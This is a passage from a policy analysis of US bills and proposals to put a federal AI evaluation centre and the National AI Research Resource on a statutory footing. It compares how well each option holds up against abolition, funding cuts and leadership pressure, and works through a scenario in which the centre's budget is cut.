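The law would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, it would expire in early 2032, in the last year of a presidential term, which is better than expiring just after an inauguration. But without a renewal, the centre would again exist only as long as the commerce secretary wanted it.

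### The bill for the National AI Research Resource

The committee approved the NAIRR bill, the CREATE AI Act, 29 to 0 on the same day. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. Two senators from each party sponsor the companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists an engineers' society and a technology trade association among the bill's supporters. Obernolte, who also sponsors this bill, argued that without shared resources, advanced research might be done only "behind closed doors by large companies".

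Obernolte included a version of the bill in a larger draft law that he released in June, though the committee's amended text may differ in detail. That version requires the National Science Foundation (NSF) to establish NAIRR within a year. It must offer computing, datasets, testbeds and an interface for "structured access" to AI models. This duty to outside researchers is much clearer than anything in the centre bill, but no developer would have to supply a model.

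The governance is less reassuring. A small NSF office would choose an operator outside government, as NSF has already done with the San Diego Supercomputer Center. But a steering group would help approve the operating plan and would direct how the operator allocates resources. The head of the White House science office would chair this group and choose its members, and could remove them.

NAIRR would gain a statute, but the president's advisers would have more control over its work. White House staff have already sent NSF a list of grants to terminate, so they might also try to stop computing awards they dislike. NSF could replace the operator for "unsatisfactory" performance, and the steering group would help set the performance measures. A safer bill would let the group set broad priorities but bar it from decisions about individual projects or users.

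### The framework and its packaging

Obernolte wrote his larger draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combines the centre and NAIRR with audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and measures for workers. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also preempt, or override, state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

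The framework describes a larger and more powerful centre than the committee's bill does.

| Subject | Centre bill | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Commerce Department; the secretary chooses where |
| Director | Secretary appoints; no term or for-cause protection | Same |
| Publication | Evaluations optional | Periodic summaries of audit findings required |
| Yearly report to Congress | From the secretary | From the director |
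| Authorized money | $20 million a year for six years | $100 million a year for three years |
| Other income | None | Fees from large developers and their auditors |
| Experts outside normal pay rules | At most 15 | No limit |
| Expiry after enactment | Five years | Three years |

The fees would go into a Treasury account that the director could spend from without a further appropriation. A rule would require developers to pay, so they could not stop after a critical report. However, the director "may" collect the fees but does not have to, so a hostile director could decline, much as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's acting director refused to request money.

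The centre would also license the auditors and could refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president would control those powers. The framework would give the centre more money and influence, but also make it more useful to a president who wanted to punish a particular company.

Putting an institution into a larger package can attract votes it would not get alone. Developers mostly want one national set of rules, so they might lobby for a package that includes both those rules and the centre. Both bills would amend the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of the annual defence bill. Congress passed that bill over President Trump's veto, and it is hard to imagine two-thirds of both chambers overriding a veto for an AI law by itself.

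But controversial measures in the same bill can also block the institution. In the same month that Democrats on the science committee voted for the centre, House Democrats rejected the framework within hours of its release. Unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about dangerous AI. The dispute was mainly about state laws and the rules for developers, but the centre and NAIRR would have failed with the rest of the bill.

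Packages also have to pass through more committees. The centre bill went to one, while a broader bill related to the CREATE AI Act went to seven. Under the framework, the centre's statute and preemption would also expire together after three years, giving opponents of preemption a reason to block the renewal of both. Attaching the centre's statute to the defence bill or a spending bill would be better, because Congress has to pass those bills anyway and few members would vote against one because of the centre.

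In July, Obernolte and others introduced the framework's rules for developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One supporter wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

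AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the centre bill after the June vote. The NAIRR bill also appears to have stalled at that stage, and the full framework is still a draft. Unless leaders add the bills to a year-end law, they will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The Senate's clauses on delayed spending

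Draft Senate spending bills for fiscal 2027 are meant to make it harder to withhold funding. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis, describes new requirements for agencies to report spending plans and notify Congress of changes. The Senate would also require NSF to open funding competitions on time, while the House version gives NSF more discretion.

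These rules would probably have exposed NSF's $1.4 billion delay earlier but might not have prevented it. NSF could open a competition in March and still choose no winners by September. Some of the rules are in the report that accompanies the bill, and courts do not normally enforce such reports. According to the same report, the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to NSF's directorates, which suggests that further instructions of this kind would achieve little.

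The bill has a stronger clause elsewhere, covering Justice Department grants for policing and crime victims. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a provision to ensure that this money goes out in a "timely, orderly, and predictable manner". NSF's grantees need the same protection, preferably with set dates. The statement's summary supports AI research at NIST and NSF but does not specify funding or duties for the AI centre.

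### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a new federal clearinghouse to organise outside testing of AI models. The proposal responds to the problem that AI developers test their own models or choose the company that does. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors that met minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse would assign each of them an auditor. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers to win future contracts.

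The proposal responds partly to *Trump v. Slaughter*. If presidents can control independent agencies, it may be safer to divide the technical work among many private auditors than to give it to one government laboratory. A president who took over the clearinghouse could not dismiss an auditor's staff, but could cancel the accreditation of a firm that reported unwelcome results, or make sure it got no assignments.

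The clearinghouse's independence would therefore depend largely on its legal form and who appointed its board. The proposal points to financial auditing, where an independent board oversees the firms that check companies' accounts. Congress set up that board as a private nonprofit funded by fees, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down one layer of its members' protection from dismissal. Courts would probably treat an AI clearinghouse with a similar board the same way. A nonprofit whose board the government did not control would be more independent, but it would face objections if Congress gave it power over companies that had not opted in.

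The fees would avoid the yearly appropriations process, but a developer could stop paying by leaving the scheme. Congress could discourage that, for instance by requiring the government to buy AI systems only from developers that took part. The clearinghouse would mainly help professional auditors, so university researchers would still need a broker such as NAIRR.

### Contractors, private funds and state computers

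The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre for the Commerce Department. An outside organisation runs such a centre under a long-term agreement with a department. The centre can pay more than the civil service, and its staff do not lose their jobs in federal layoffs. But the Commerce Department would still fund it and set most of its tasks.

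Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have companies pool money in an independently managed fund. The fund would pay only assessors with a good record of testing and strong internal security. A president could not dismiss its managers or withhold its money, but companies could stop contributing.

The EPIC Act, a bill first introduced in 2024, would create a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST's work. The money could pay for visiting researchers or equipment when appropriations fall short. But Congress might treat the donations as a reason to provide less, and the foundation would not protect the AI centre's director or mission.

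States can also run their own brokers. New York's Empire AI consortium gives computing time to researchers at its member universities, and a 2025 California law provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute. These resources do not depend on Congress or the president, although many of their users rely on federal grants. States cannot easily replace the AI centre because they lack its access to classified information.

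### The proposals against six kinds of pressure

The tables show whether each proposal would make the six main methods of weakening an institution harder to use. The first table covers measures before Congress.

| Method | Centre bill | NAIRR bill, framework version | Full framework: AI centre | Senate spending clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Yes, for five years: the secretary must keep a centre | Yes: NSF must maintain NAIRR | Yes, but only for three years | No: they give neither body a statute |
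| Mission change | Partly: testing is a duty, but the director chooses what to test and publish | Partly: NSF must offer broad access, but White House advisers influence allocation | Partly: it lists 27 duties, but the director sets priorities | Slightly: the report objects to shifts in NSF's spending |
| Dismissal of leaders | No: no term or protection | Partly: an outside operator employs its own managers | No: no term or protection | No: the report only expresses alarm at the science board's dismissal |
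| Lower appropriation | No: it provides no money | No: it leaves funding to Congress and willing agencies | Partly: the director may charge fees | No: Congress decides again next year |
| Withholding | No: it sets no spending deadline | No: it sets no spending deadline | Partly: the money does not expire, but officials can still delay it | Partly: reports expose delays without ending them |
| Empty posts | Slightly: it sets a deadline only for the first director | Slightly: the NSF office must have three full-time posts | Slightly: it removes the cap on experts but requires no hiring | No: they do not require the two bodies to fill posts |

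The second table covers the other proposals.

| Method | Clearinghouse | National AI laboratory | Pooled private fund | NIST foundation | State computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Yes, if Congress creates it by statute | Partly: the department can let the agreement lapse | Yes: no government owns it | No: it does not protect the AI centre | Yes, against Washington; the state can still close it |
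| Mission change | Partly: auditors keep their expertise, but the clearinghouse sets standards | Partly: the agreement limits sudden changes | Yes, against government; donors may have influence | No: NIST still directs the work | Yes, against Washington |
| Dismissal of leaders | Only if the president does not control the board | Partly: the contractor employs them | Yes: no official appoints them | No: the secretary still chooses the centre's director | Yes: the president does not appoint them |
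| Lower appropriation | Partly: fees help while developers take part | No: the department pays | Yes, but donors can leave | Partly: gifts can fill a small gap | Yes, unless the state makes the cut |
| Withholding | Partly: it depends on who holds the fees | No: the department can delay payment | Yes: the fund holds its own money | Partly: the foundation controls its gifts | Mostly: users may still lose federal grants |
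| Empty posts | Partly: auditors hire their own staff | Yes: the contractor does the hiring | Yes: the fund does the hiring | Partly: gifts can pay for visiting researchers | Yes: the state or its universities hire |

The private fund would best withstand government pressure because it is outside government, but unlike the centre, it would have no authority and no access to classified information. A sensible plan would therefore keep the centre, establish it in statute, and place as much computing and research as possible with outside operators.

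### When $20 million becomes $8 million

Suppose Congress passes the centre bill and a hostile president later takes office. Congress still supports the centre, but its spending committees are short of money. They appropriate $8 million for the year, which is legal even though the law authorizes $20 million.

The centre's 30 staff cost $200,000 each, or $6 million in total, which leaves $2 million for testing. The president cannot close the centre, so the commerce secretary appoints a director who sees little value in it. The new director leaves ten posts empty and spends only half the testing budget. The centre now spends $5 million, a quarter of what Congress authorized.

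The centre might evaluate two Chinese models and one American model that year and publish nothing. This would probably meet its legal duties, since the bill does not say how many systems it must test. The empty posts would also be hard to challenge as withholding.

Whether NIST could spend the remaining $3 million elsewhere depends on the wording of the appropriation. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided "up to" $10 million for the centre. If it used the same words here, NIST could probably spend the $3 million on its other laboratories. If Congress instead required NIST to spend "not less than" $8 million on the centre, NIST would have to keep the money for the centre. NIST's main research funds usually don't expire, so a pocket rescission in August would not make the $3 million lapse, but officials could keep delaying spending it.

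A supportive Congress could fix much of this in its next spending bill by requiring NIST to commit the centre's full $8 million appropriation by 30 June, spend at least $2 million of it on testing American frontier systems, and publish a summary of each test. The president could veto the bill, but a veto would also block money for the rest of the Commerce Department. If NIST complied, the centre's spending would rise by 60 per cent without a larger appropriation. Raising the authorization from $20 million to $100 million would not by itself give the centre more money.

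Under the framework, the director could also charge developers fees to cover the missing $12 million. A hostile director would not do so unless Congress made the fees compulsory and set a minimum amount.
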